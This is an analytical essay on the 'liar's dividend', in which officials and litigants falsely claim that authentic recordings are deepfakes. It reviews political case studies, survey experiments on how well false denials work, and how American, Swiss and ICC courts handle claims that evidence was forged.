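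The case is still useful because the doubt hurt a government instead of protecting it. Officials had been evasive about the illness, and people did not believe them when they released a real recording. Alimardani and Rigot describe a more dangerous example of such distrust in Iran in June 2025. After decades of official lies, some Iranians assumed that the government was inventing the civilian deaths from American and Israeli strikes, until they saw the damage themselves. People also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, and forged alerts circulated among the real ones.

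A 2023 case in Sudan was closer to Gabon's. Rumours spread that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, who led the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, was dead. When his Twitter account posted an audio message, people wondered whether AI had produced it, but an analysis arranged by WITNESS found it was very probably authentic. Unlike anyone who appears in a leaked tape, leaders in this position can end the argument by appearing in person, if they are well enough.

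### Specific and blanket denials

The claims of forgery in these cases differ most in how much they gave other people to check.

| Case | What the claim of forgery covered | Who had the best evidence | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiagarajan | Two particular clips | Whoever made the recordings, still unknown | He changed ministries, for reasons nobody confirmed |
| White House window | One video, with a reason | The White House | Nothing |
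| Minab | Images of missile fragments that were "possibly" AI | The American military | The military found itself responsible but held back its report |
| French riots | Unnamed images | The people who filmed, and the police | No known effect |
| Gabon | One video | The government, which could produce the president | A coup attempt failed |

A specific denial is risky for a liar because others can check it. Many staff in the building could check Trump's claim about the windows, and his own press team had already answered the question it raised. The claim about Peshawar named a place, so fact-checkers knew where to look. Thiagarajan identified the clips he was disputing, and outside experts concluded that he was probably wrong about one and possibly right about the other. If he had said only that fakes of him were circulating, nobody could have told which clip he was wrong about.

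Macron's version avoids this risk because it refers to no particular file. It is weak evidence of whether he was being honest, since he would have been right to complain about the fakes. But an innocent official usually gains by identifying the false picture, because exposing it also discredits whoever spread it. Holding back at first can be reasonable, since a president answering reporters abroad may not have a list to hand, and repeating a fake can spread it further. Those reasons weaken after a few days, once the president's staff have had time to publish examples.

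Trump's remark about Minab is even harder to refute, because nobody can disprove the claim that an image might be AI-generated. Lawyers for Tesla and for January 6 defendants have made the same kind of claim in court. The sensible reply is to ask why forgery is likely in the particular instance. Trump said Iran is good at making fakes. That justifies distrusting images that only Iran vouches for, but it does little to undermine a finding by American investigators.

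Access to records mattered more than access to experts. All five disputes attracted specialists, partly because heads of government and ministers are famous. Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, told Rest of World that detection tools are not available to the people who need them most, and a village that accuses an army unit of a killing could not count on help from three laboratories. But even the specialists worked mostly with copies from the internet. Other people held the originals, the firing records and the contractor's name. In the two American cases, the government of the man raising the doubt held them. The police commander whose department keeps the duty roster is in the same position.

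Doubt is most likely to have changed the outcome in the Indian case. Thiagarajan's party had to decide what to do with him within weeks, and nobody had published an independent test by then. In Minab, investigators reached their conclusion despite the doubt, and withheld records caused the delay. In the other three cases, nobody can separate any effect of the doubt from the effects of other events.

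### How common false denials are

Five cases are too few to show how often politicians get away with a false denial. WITNESS is well placed to know how often people try, because journalists bring disputed files to its Rapid Response Force. Gregory told Rest of World in 2023 that the group was seeing more synthetic media and "more claims of fake when not". He mentioned Myanmar, where the army had dismissed real evidence of human rights abuses as fake.

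In a TED talk the same year, he described three audio clips that people had called deepfakes. Experts found the Sudanese clip authentic. They could not decide about one from West Africa because of background noise and the poor quality of the copy on Twitter. They judged the third, Thiagarajan's, at least partly real. None of the three was proven fake, which suggests that false or mistaken claims of forgery are not rare among the files WITNESS receives.

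Three clips are too few to establish a rate, however, and even a full tally of the group's cases would not give one for politics in general, because reporters send in recordings that are hard to judge and worth a story. They have no need to send in the window video, which the press team had already settled, or an obvious fake. A proper count would have to cover every damaging recording of a politician in a given period and record who denied it, how specifically, and what investigators eventually found.

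In many known cases, the denial failed. Reuters had already verified the boats that Trump said did not exist, and Farid found nothing wrong with the window video. When Ardol, a Sudanese public figure, blamed AI for an authentic recording, people replying to his tweet openly disbelieved him. False denials that failed are easier to find than those that succeeded, because a denial counts as false only once somebody has shown that the recording is real. If a lie worked perfectly, the records would list the case as an unresolved dispute, like the one over the 26-second clip from Tamil Nadu, or list the recording as a fake.

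A denial that fact-checkers reject may still persuade voters. Rijul Gupta, DeepMedia's chief executive, worried that a politician's supporters might believe a denial even when the recording was genuine, and there is no measure of what supporters believed in these cases. The cases could also mislead in the opposite direction, because politicians who expect exposure may confess, apologise or say nothing, and lists of denials omit their recordings.

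## Experiments on whether a false denial works

In a real scandal, nobody can observe how voters would have reacted if the politician had kept quiet. Researchers can test the effect of a denial by showing people an authentic recording and choosing at random who also reads a false denial. Only a few have done so, and almost all of them studied politicians.

### Five surveys of American adults

For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. AI video has improved greatly since then, so the participants had seen far fewer convincing fakes than people have today.

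Each participant learned about a real scandal in which a politician had made offensive or embarrassing remarks, mostly about race, ethnicity or gender. The scandals involved four men, two Democrats and two Republicans, none of whom was in office or running for it. In two experiments, some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript. The other three experiments used only text.

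In most of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or claimed that the story was false, in words the researchers had written for him. In one version of the claim, he tried to raise doubt by arguing that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out ...", as Williamson quotes it in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. In the other, he tried to rally supporters by saying that his opponents would say anything to hurt him. If participants had watched the video, he called it a deepfake.

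Participants rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Schiff and colleagues combined the four answers and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Among participants who had read about the scandal, the doubting claim raised support by an average of 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the rallying claim by 0.21. A rise of 0.2 would move a typical participant above about 58% of those who saw no denial. In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read the transcript and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim.

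That is a noticeable gain from one short statement, but the setting favoured the politician. Participants read his reply immediately after the scandal, and usually nobody contradicted it.

### Text and video

The false claims were much less effective against video. In February 2021, neither version significantly raised support among people who had watched the clip. Schiff and colleagues repeated this experiment in November 2022 with 4,432 people. The table shows the gain in support over silence, in standard deviations, and excludes the question about donations. The 95% confidence intervals are based on standard errors in the paper's *Supporting Material*.

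| Claim | Against text | Against video |
|---|---|---|
| Raising doubt | 0.25 (0.15 to 0.35) | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.17) |
| Rallying supporters | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25) |

The doubting claim again had no clear effect against video. A modest benefit remains possible, though, because the interval reaches 0.17, which is as large as the average gain against text. The rallying claim raised support this time, and the gain was not significantly smaller than against text.

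Schiff and colleagues could not establish why the rallying claim had started to work. By the later experiment, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen to 8%, from 22% in early 2021. The later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling may have been stronger. It used a different survey company, whose participants paid much closer attention: 96% passed both attention checks, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment.

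The denials of text and video also differed in content. A politician facing a written report only had to call it false, while one facing a video had to say that somebody had forged it. People may find an accusation of forgery harder to accept, regardless of how much they trust video.

Listeners seem more likely to doubt authentic recordings than they used to be. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, asked 1,768 people to judge audio clips and compared their answers with a 2021 baseline. Participants recognised fakes about as well as before (71.2%, compared with 72.9%), but they wrongly rejected 36% of authentic clips, up from 27%. A listening test makes people more suspicious than usual, and this one involved neither denials nor video. Still, greater doubt about authentic recordings would help a liar, so the American figures for video may be too low for today.

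Barari, Lucas and Munger report in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that, even without a denial, people often mistook an authentic video for a deepfake when it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

### Doubt and loyalty

Both claims had broad appeal, although Schiff and colleagues had expected them to work on different people. They had predicted that doubt would move independents most, and that the rallying claim would move the politician's own party. The rallying claim raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing one.

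Those averages combine the responses of two parties that reacted differently. Among members of the politician's own party who read the transcript in the largest experiment, the share who agreed that they would support him rose from 23% to 40% after the doubting claim. In the opposing party, that share rose only from 3% to 6%, although the share who strongly disagreed fell from 72% to 55%. Most of the votes a false claim saves would therefore probably come from people already inclined to support the politician.

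It is less clear whether people came to doubt the scandal itself. In three of the experiments, belief in it did not change significantly. Schiff and colleagues suspected their question was ambiguous, so in another experiment in November 2022 they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no reply, 44% believed he had, compared with 36% after the doubting claim and 35% after the rallying claim. Of the people who stopped believing, more moved to the neutral answer than to disbelief.

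A false claim could also help a politician without changing what anyone believes. It might give supporters an excuse to stay loyal, or make the politician look willing to fight the press. The experiments do not separate these possibilities.

### Apologies, plain denials and fact-checks

In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues compared the doubting claim with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher with the doubting claim than with the apology (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.18). It was 0.05 standard deviations higher with the plain denial than with the apology, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the difference between the doubting claim and the plain denial.

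This result complicates the idea of a liar's dividend, because politicians could say "I never said that" long before deepfakes. If a plain denial does nearly as well, much of the gain in these experiments may be the ordinary benefit of lying. Schiff and colleagues reply that worry about misinformation may have made plain denials more effective too, but their experiment could not test this.

Fact-checking appeared to cancel the gain. In spring 2021, some participants read the doubting claim followed by a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation that the politician had made the remarks as reported. Support for the politician was then 0.01 standard deviations lower than when the politician stayed silent. Without the fact-check, it was 0.08 higher. Both differences have a margin of error of about 0.09, so the gain without a fact-check was not quite statistically significant.

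Politicians can also respond to fact-checkers, and few people look for corrections. At the end of this experiment, Schiff and colleagues offered participants links on how to spot fake news and deepfakes, and fewer than 2% clicked on them.

None of the four experiments that compared false claims with silence found a significant fall in trust in the media. The estimates ranged from a fall of 0.08 standard deviations to a rise of 0.03, so one false claim is unlikely to do much damage, though years of them might. Trust was already low, with between 23% and 33% of participants who saw no denial saying they trusted the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the doubting claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that reporters got the story right.

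### A German experiment with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) argue in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that it was premature to conclude that false claims fail against video. In early 2024, they recruited participants through German-language social media and a survey-sharing site. After excluding people who answered carelessly, they kept 182, most of them students.

Participants watched authentic footage of an American politician slurring their words during a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants imagined finding the video on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

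Participants rated the politician's leadership on a seven-point scale. Phelan scored 4.39 when he called the video a deepfake and 2.97 when he apologised. Comey's scores were 4.07 and 3.01, respectively. On average, ratings were 1.22 points higher after the false claim than after the apology (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 1.6). This difference is about one standard deviation, several times the gains in the American experiments.

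The false claim also affected whether people thought the footage was manipulated. They rated it from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. Phelan's video averaged 5.21 after the false claim and 4.09 after the apology. Comey's averaged 4.12 after the false claim and 3.32 after the apology, so her false claim left people undecided on average.

Grohmann and colleagues conclude that the false claim improved the politician's ratings partly by making people think the video was fake. Their mediation analysis multiplies two estimates. The claim raised suspicion of the video by 0.94 points, and each extra point of suspicion was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. The product is about 0.20 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.37), a sixth of the total effect.

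Even that sixth is uncertain, because Grohmann and colleagues could randomly assign the statements but not people's suspicion that the video was fake. People who liked the politician for some other reason may have been more willing to think it was fake.

The apology may explain much of the rest, since in it the politician accepted that the video was real and showed them drunk at work. No group saw the politician stay silent, so the experiment cannot show how much the false claim helped and how much the apology hurt.

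### Whether the two results conflict

| | American experiments with video | German experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
| Participants | About 3,400 adults, similar to the population in age, sex and race | 182 people, mostly students |
| Content of the video | Offensive remarks | Slurred speech |
| Alternative to the false claim | Silence | Apology |
| Outcome | Willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate | Perceived leadership |
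| Gain from raising doubt | None detected | About one standard deviation |

Both results could be correct. If voters punish a politician much more for admitting drunkenness than for saying nothing, calling the video a deepfake could work far better than apologising but no better than staying silent. Schiff and colleagues found a gap of only 0.10 between the doubting claim and an apology, but their participants had read about offensive remarks. An apology may repair the damage from a remark better than the damage from being drunk in parliament.

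Some of the videos were also easier to doubt than others. A clip of a politician making an offensive remark shows the offence itself, whereas slurred speech might be caused by illness, tiredness or slowed footage. Grohmann and colleagues add that participants found half of the American videos somewhat familiar, which may have made them harder to deny. Their own German participants were unlikely to know either politician and could not vote for them.

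Researchers still disagree about how firmly people believe what they see. Schiff and colleagues suggest that authentic video may be so believable that politicians gain little by calling it fake. Grohmann and colleagues think viewers adjust their judgement to what the politician says. Some of that adjustment must come from the apology, which told the comparison group that the video was real. To settle the question, researchers would have to test silence, an apology, a plain denial and a deepfake claim as responses to the same video, with a large and recent sample.

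### When somebody else calls the video fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used videos of people who were not national politicians in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They mainly studied fabricated videos, but some participants saw unaltered footage of an actor with a false warning that it was a deepfake.

In April 2023, Americans watched a fictional local official, John Carter, admit to taking a bribe. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated his guilt at 2.18 with no warning and 1.29 with a false warning. The share who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. In September 2024, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confess that someone had seen her eating meat. Belief that this had happened fell only from 2.00 to 1.56, a difference that could be due to chance.

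The two experiments differed in country, year, offence and style of video as well as in who was accused, and the groups had only 38 to 60 people each, so the results don't show that false claims of forgery protect male officials better than young women. The warning also appeared to come from the social media platform. Viewers may trust a platform more than an accused person, who has an obvious reason to lie.

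The same experiments suggest that a true claim of forgery helps honest people too little. Of the participants correctly warned that the Carter video was a deepfake, 47% still judged him guilty because of it. Half of those who accepted that the Palmer video was fake still relied on it to conclude that someone had seen her eating meat.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found a similar pattern with 1,250 British participants. In a deepfake video, a fabricated witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Warning viewers that the video was a deepfake lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but they still rated him guiltier than people who had never seen the video did. Participants in these experiments may have treated the video as part of a made-up story, so people might discount a known fake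 more heavily in real life.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have compared a false denial by a powerful person with the same denial by an ordinary one. The experiments in which the accused person makes the denial all concern politicians, including one in which mock jurors judging a governor assessed a chat screenshot. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested deepfake labels on a political speech. None of these experiments involves a poor person, a private person or an intimate video. It therefore appears that nobody has measured whether doubt about recordings protects ordinary people more or less than powerful people.

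Comey is the only woman in these experiments who makes a false denial herself. Her denial earned her 1.06 points more than an apology, while Phelan's earned him 1.42 more. There were so few participants that the true difference between the two could be zero or large. The two politicians also appeared in different videos.

The American results hint that a false denial may not help private people much. They have no party to rally, so they would have to rely mainly on general doubt about recordings, and raising that doubt showed no clear benefit against video in either experiment. A woman whose former partner leaks an intimate video could blame him, much as a politician blames opponents, but the benefit may depend on her colleagues liking her enough to react as a party's supporters would.

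Researchers could compare how much a false denial helps a government minister and a nurse by filming an actor and telling participants, at random, that the person is one or the other. They would also choose at random who reads the denial, and could ask participants whether they would still hire the person. If the denial raised the minister's rating by 0.2 standard deviations and the nurse's by 0.1, the experiment would need about 12,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than half the number Schiff and colleagues recruited for all five of their experiments.

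## How courts treat a claim that evidence was faked

The people in those experiments saw a recording, read a denial and gave an opinion, but in an American jury trial, a judge first decides whether the jury may see the recording. The jury then decides how far to believe it, so someone who calls the recording fake can still persuade the jury after failing to persuade the judge to exclude it.

### Admission and weight

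Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item has to authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is probably what that party says it is. The judge does not have to believe this. A judge who thinks a recording is 30% likely to be genuine should still let the jury see it if reasonable jurors could put the figure above 50%.

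The standard is usually easy to meet. Leiken and Park give the example of Wendy, who says that Dan stole her wallet and wrote to her demanding $100 for its return. She can meet the standard by testifying that the letter is the one she received or, if he used Signal, that the transcript shows their conversation. Dan's lawyer can cross-examine her, and she commits perjury if she knowingly lies. An expert can also copy the messages directly from her phone and certify the copy. The certified copy needs no witness, but Dan's side must have notice and a chance to object.

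Evidence also has to be relevant, meaning it makes some fact that matters in the case more or less probable. In terms of Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio must differ from 1, so even a recording with a ratio of 2 qualifies. The rules leave it mostly to the jurors to decide how much weight to give the recording.

Judges can exclude relevant evidence that is likely to confuse or prejudice the jury, and they have used this power to exclude general evidence that forgery is possible. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court agreed that the defence should not demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to Peterson's case. In the bribery experiment by Reitinger and colleagues, a forging tool had a large effect on mock jurors, but a real judge might exclude such a tool unless the defence could link it to the disputed messages.

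### Chats in American and Swiss courts

Yadav and colleagues searched American judicial opinions for cases in which WhatsApp chats might have served as evidence, and found 228. The chats were major evidence in 79 cases and minor evidence in 76. In the other 73, WhatsApp came up for another reason, such as notifying someone of a lawsuit. No judge rejected a chat because somebody could have forged it, and nobody made an argument based on cryptographic deniability.

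Some defendants have called messages used as evidence unreliable. In *United States v. Ojimba*, the defendant objected that many messages were incomplete and that WhatsApp was vulnerable to hacking. The judge found no persuasive evidence for this and left the reliability of the messages to the jury. In other cases, senders deleted messages and claimed that the recipients' screenshots were forged, but analysts recovered the originals from the senders' phones.

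Collins and colleagues examined 341 Swiss criminal decisions in French and Italian that mentioned WhatsApp. Chats served as evidence in 140. Parties disputed the messages in only two cases, and the judges accepted the messages in both. In one, a woman suggested that someone had altered the documents or changed the sender's name in the app. The judges found this unconvincing and refused to order an analysis of the phones, partly because the result would not have changed their decision. In the other, a man said somebody had impersonated him from a new phone number. The judges thought the content of the messages pointed to him and found such an elaborate plot implausible.

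Privacy features sometimes made suspects look worse. An American investigator seeking a search warrant mentioned that criminals often use WhatsApp because of its strong encryption. In one Swiss case, the judges treated the disappearance of messages from a defendant's phone as a further sign of guilt.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that deniability is ineffective in court, and Collins and colleagues conclude that it seems irrelevant there. Both conclusions describe these cases fairly, but hardly anyone made a well-argued challenge, so the cases provide little evidence of how judges would treat one. Both such challenges in Switzerland failed, but even if half of such challenges succeeded, there would be a one-in-four chance of two failing in a row.

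The surveys also cover only written decisions. An American jury that acquits because it doubts that a chat is authentic does not give its reasons. A prosecutor who offers a lenient plea deal because the evidence looks weak may leave no written ruling.

### Whether deniability has failed

Leiken and Park repeated the American search for more recent cases and found the same pattern, but think the courts are working as intended. If judges excluded everything that somebody could have faked, including testimony and letters, juries would have almost nothing to consider. On this view, a judge who understood the cryptography perfectly would still admit the chats.

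Deniability still has an effect, in their view, because a proponent without a mathematical proof has to rely on witnesses and corroboration.

Leiken and Park suggest that designers should think about credibility as well as cryptographic deniability. They divide it into three parts:

- Retention is how long a system keeps a message by default.
- Ease of forgery includes the skill, tools and money a forger needs, as well as whether forgery is technically possible.
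- The threshold of believability is how good a forgery must be to convince a particular audience.

Cryptographers have concentrated on the second part, but disappearing messages might help a sender more, since the recipient would usually have no messages to show as evidence. Even so, the Swiss defendant's missing messages counted against him.

Leiken and Park's main historical example is Alger Hiss, a former American diplomat accused of passing government papers to a Soviet spy ring. The prosecution relied on typed documents, which Hiss called forgeries. Leiken and Park argue that the courts were right to let jurors see the documents anyway. As support, they say that two juries reached the same verdict after hearing different testimony.

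That last point is mistaken. The first jury could not agree, and only the second, in January 1950, convicted Hiss of perjury. He alleged "forgery by typewriter" at his sentencing, and his lawyers later developed the claim in an unsuccessful request for a new trial. The case shows that judges have long admitted disputed documents, but it is poor evidence that juries can recognise a forgery.

The disagreement is partly about whether deniability is meant to keep chats out of court or only to avoid creating a signature that proves authorship. The protocol offers only the latter. Leiken and Park argue persuasively that judges should admit deniable chats, but that does not settle whether juries will weigh them correctly. Nobody knows how many of the 295 chats in the two surveys were genuine, so the surveys cannot show how often courts were wrong.

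Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University are more doubtful. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), they point out that the rules assume judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic well enough for the process to work. The detection studies suggest that this assumption is unsafe for good fake videos. Leiken and Park accept part of the criticism, because jurors know that witnesses lie but may not think of forgery when they look at a chat.

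### The deepfake defence

Lawyers have begun to suggest that recordings may be deepfakes, sometimes without claiming that they are. The best-known example comes from a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in 2018 while Autopilot was on. His family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements, including a 2016 conference interview in which he said Teslas could already drive themselves more safely than a person.

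Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details of the statements and that, like many public figures, he was often the subject of deepfakes. In April 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument deeply troubling because it would let famous people say anything in public and then avoid responsibility for it. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours. Tesla settled the case a year later, before trial.

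Musk's fame was a weak reason to doubt this interview, although it does make fakes of him more likely. He gave the interview in front of an audience more than a year before the first deepfakes appeared on Reddit, and the video had been online since then. Tesla could also have asked Musk whether he had said the words.

Two men prosecuted over the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, questioned whether evidence against them was authentic. Guy Reffitt's lawyer suggested that images of him might be deepfakes, but the prosecution also had testimony from Reffitt's son, who had secretly recorded him talking about the attack, and from a man who had travelled to Washington with him. The jury convicted Reffitt on every count in March 2022. Joshua Doolin, whose defence questioned the authenticity of video, was convicted in 2023.

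In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated, according to the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026). Under the Canadian Judicial Council's guidance, judges should not accept such a claim just because the technology exists, but they should consider the other evidence before dismissing it.

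Unsupported claims may still influence a jury. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told jurors without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the defence won. The plaintiff had to ask the court to overturn the verdict, and a federal judge in New York did so, though nobody can know whether the remark affected the jury's decision.

A large company, two rioters and a defendant challenging the police have all made these claims, so the tactic is not confined to the powerful, but there are too few cases to tell who benefits most. The Tesla and Reffitt cases had unusually good corroboration, and a court would find it harder to assess the same claim about a secret recording of two people in a room.

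### Fabricated evidence in court

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), the reverse of the Tesla case, plaintiffs without a lawyer in a California housing dispute submitted fabricated videos of real people as genuine testimony. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that one supposed witness spoke in a flat, disjointed voice and kept repeating the same expressions. She threw out the case that September.

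The plaintiffs made the videos with little money, and the judge noticed the problem without an expert. But courts may still miss better fakes, and forgeries that succeed will not appear in any list of cases. Leiken and Park think an opponent will usually notice a forged chat, because people know which messages they received. Proving the forgery is harder, although the opponent can at least show the jury their own phone. A secret recording often has no second copy to compare it with.

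A forgery can also do harm before the other side can challenge it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to a federal indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the charges without giving a reason on the court docket, and the fabrication became public when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has established that AI was involved. The accused has no lawyer in the room when a grand jury decides whether to indict, so the adversarial testing that Leiken and Park rely on comes later.

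Rule-makers learned of the Texas case through a survey of federal judges. Only 15 of the 931 who responded had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026). Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that an objection consisting only of the word "deepfake" would fail in most federal courtrooms.

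The figure of 15 suggests, reassuringly, that people rarely raise the issue, but it cannot include fakes that nobody noticed. It also leaves out state courts, which handle most American trials and heard both *Mendones* and the Tesla case.

### Rule 901(c) and Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group mostly of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a response to deepfake claims called Rule 901(c). It has two steps:

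1. The party challenging an item as AI-generated must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it, in whole or part, with generative AI.
2. If the challenger does so, the proponent must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

Under the first step, calling a recording a deepfake is not enough to make the opponent defend it. The second step gives the judge more power than usual. If the judge thinks a recording is 40% likely to be genuine, the jury might still see it under the present rule, but the judge would exclude it under the draft.

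A witness's testimony is normally enough to authenticate a recording, but the committee's explanatory note adds that it would not ordinarily satisfy the second step, because a witness may honestly mistake a deepfake for a real recording. This makes less sense for a witness who saw the event and recorded it than for one who only recognises a voice, and a judge should be able to give the first witness's testimony much more weight.

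The draft also leaves some doubt about whether a sworn denial, such as a man's testimony that he never said the words on a recording, is enough for the first step. If it is, a liar willing to risk perjury can force the inquiry, but if it is not, an innocent man may have to find technical flaws in a file he has never been able to examine. The draft also covers only generative AI, and he may be unable to tell whether the forger used that or ordinary editing. The committee is asking experts whether to extend the draft to other kinds of AI.

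Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a facial-recognition match reported by a technician who only ran the software. A party offering such evidence without an expert would have to meet the same standard as for human expert testimony, by showing that the AI's output rests on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

The committee published a first version of the rule for comment in August 2025. Many people thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad, and the American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could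 accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

Rule 707 would probably also apply to deepfake detectors. If a litigant uploads a recording to a website and gets a score of "92% fake", that score is a technical conclusion generated by AI, so he would ordinarily need an expert to present it to the jury. The judge might still consider the score when deciding whether to investigate the recording, since most evidence rules do not bind judges on preliminary questions.

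Neither draft Rule 901(c) nor the revised Rule 707 is in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' May *Meeting Agenda* (2026) describes Rule 901(c) as prepared but not approved. At that meeting, the committee kept the draft in reserve because courts had seen so few deepfake disputes, and declined to publish the revised Rule 707 for another round of comment. It planned to discuss both rules with technical experts in October. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the purpose of that session was to decide whether the rules were necessary at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

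### Synthetic doubt at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people accused of war crimes and other atrocities, and its judges decide the facts without a jury. The court relies heavily on videos from places where witnesses may be dead or in hiding. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, Dashti (2026) uses the term "synthetic doubt" to mean an objection that a digital item may be AI-generated or manipulated. No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind.

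Dashti proposes that the party offering a piece of evidence first explain where it came from and how investigators preserved it. The objector would then have to give a concrete reason for doubting it, such as inconsistent metadata, several conflicting versions or a preliminary concern from an expert. If the reason is good enough, the judges would carry out a review suited to the importance of the evidence. They could order the release of the original file, hear an expert, give the evidence less weight or, in exceptional cases, exclude it.

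This is legally difficult because the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, forbids judges to shift the burden of proof to the accused. Dashti answers that the accused would only have to explain the doubt, not prove that the item was fake. An accused who gave no good reason could still argue that the item deserved little weight, and the prosecution would still have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The court already requires defendants to give notice of an alibi without making them prove it.

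The proposal would ask less of a challenger than the American draft. A missing original might justify a review at the ICC, but would seldom be enough by itself for a reasonable person to find that someone used AI to fabricate a video, as the American draft requires. Dashti would also lower the threshold when the other side controls the original file or the collection notes, so that a party could not withhold material and then complain that the objection lacked detail.

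This may let through too many objections. Dashti notes that messaging apps often strip metadata and that reposting separates videos from their sources, so many authentic war videos will have the defects that can trigger a review. For example, the ICC's 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli relied on videos of executions that had circulated on social media. If a missing original is enough to trigger a review, a commander could challenge many such videos. The judges would then have to limit the work each review takes, perhaps by doing little more than checking the video against satellite images and witness statements they already have.

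### Who can afford an expert

The rules and proposals distribute the cost of a dispute differently.

| Rule | What the challenger must show | What the proponent must show | Who is most likely to need an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a), in force | Nothing, though a bare claim of forgery usually fails | Enough for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine | The challenger |
| Rule 901(c), draft | Enough for a reasonable person to find AI fabrication | That the item is probably genuine, if the challenger succeeds | First the challenger, then the proponent |
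| Rule 707, draft | Nothing | That the AI's output is reliable | The proponent |
| Dashti's ICC proposal | A concrete reason for doubt | Where the item came from, with more detail if the judges ask | Either side, if the judges order a full review |

Under the current American rule, Wendy can authenticate a chat simply by testifying, and Dan can easily dispute it by showing a different version on his own phone. Leiken and Park think this may work better than calling a cryptographer, because the other side may find an expert who contradicts the cryptographer, and the jury may believe the wrong one. The tobacco industry, for example, avoided liability for decades with experts who disputed the link between smoking and cancer.

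Rule 901(c) could favour a rich challenger over a poor proponent. Suppose a prisoner sues over a beating, using a bystander's video, and the city's lawyers hire an analyst who finds suspicious irregularities in the file. If the judge considers this enough for the first step, the prisoner must show that the video is probably genuine. He might need an analyst of his own, even though the bystander is willing to testify that she filmed it.

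A poor person framed by a skilful forgery may be unable to pass the first step without an expert, and the judge may then let the jury see the recording based on ordinary testimony that it is genuine. Federal courts can pay for an expert when a criminal defendant cannot afford one, but people in civil cases generally have to pay for their own. If the examination costs more than the amount in dispute, contesting even an obvious fake makes little financial sense.

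Rule 707 would help a defendant wrongly identified by facial recognition, because the prosecution would ordinarily have to provide an expert the defence could question. It would also make it more expensive for the defendant to show the jury a detector's result on a forged recording.

A neutral expert would remove some of this inequality. Dashti recommends that the ICC have access to one. American federal judges can already appoint one, although in most civil cases the parties pay, in shares the judge sets. The expert would still need the original file and any related records.

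Courts can obtain those records when voters, employers and journalists cannot. In the prisoner's case, a judge could order the police department to hand over the duty roster and the station's own footage, and could penalise it for destroying them. Leiken and Park cite a 2011 case in which a court punished a company for deleting files after a lawsuit began. Nobody could recover the files, but the remaining metadata proved they had been deleted. The prisoner would probably need a lawyer to ask for the roster, but not a forensic expert.

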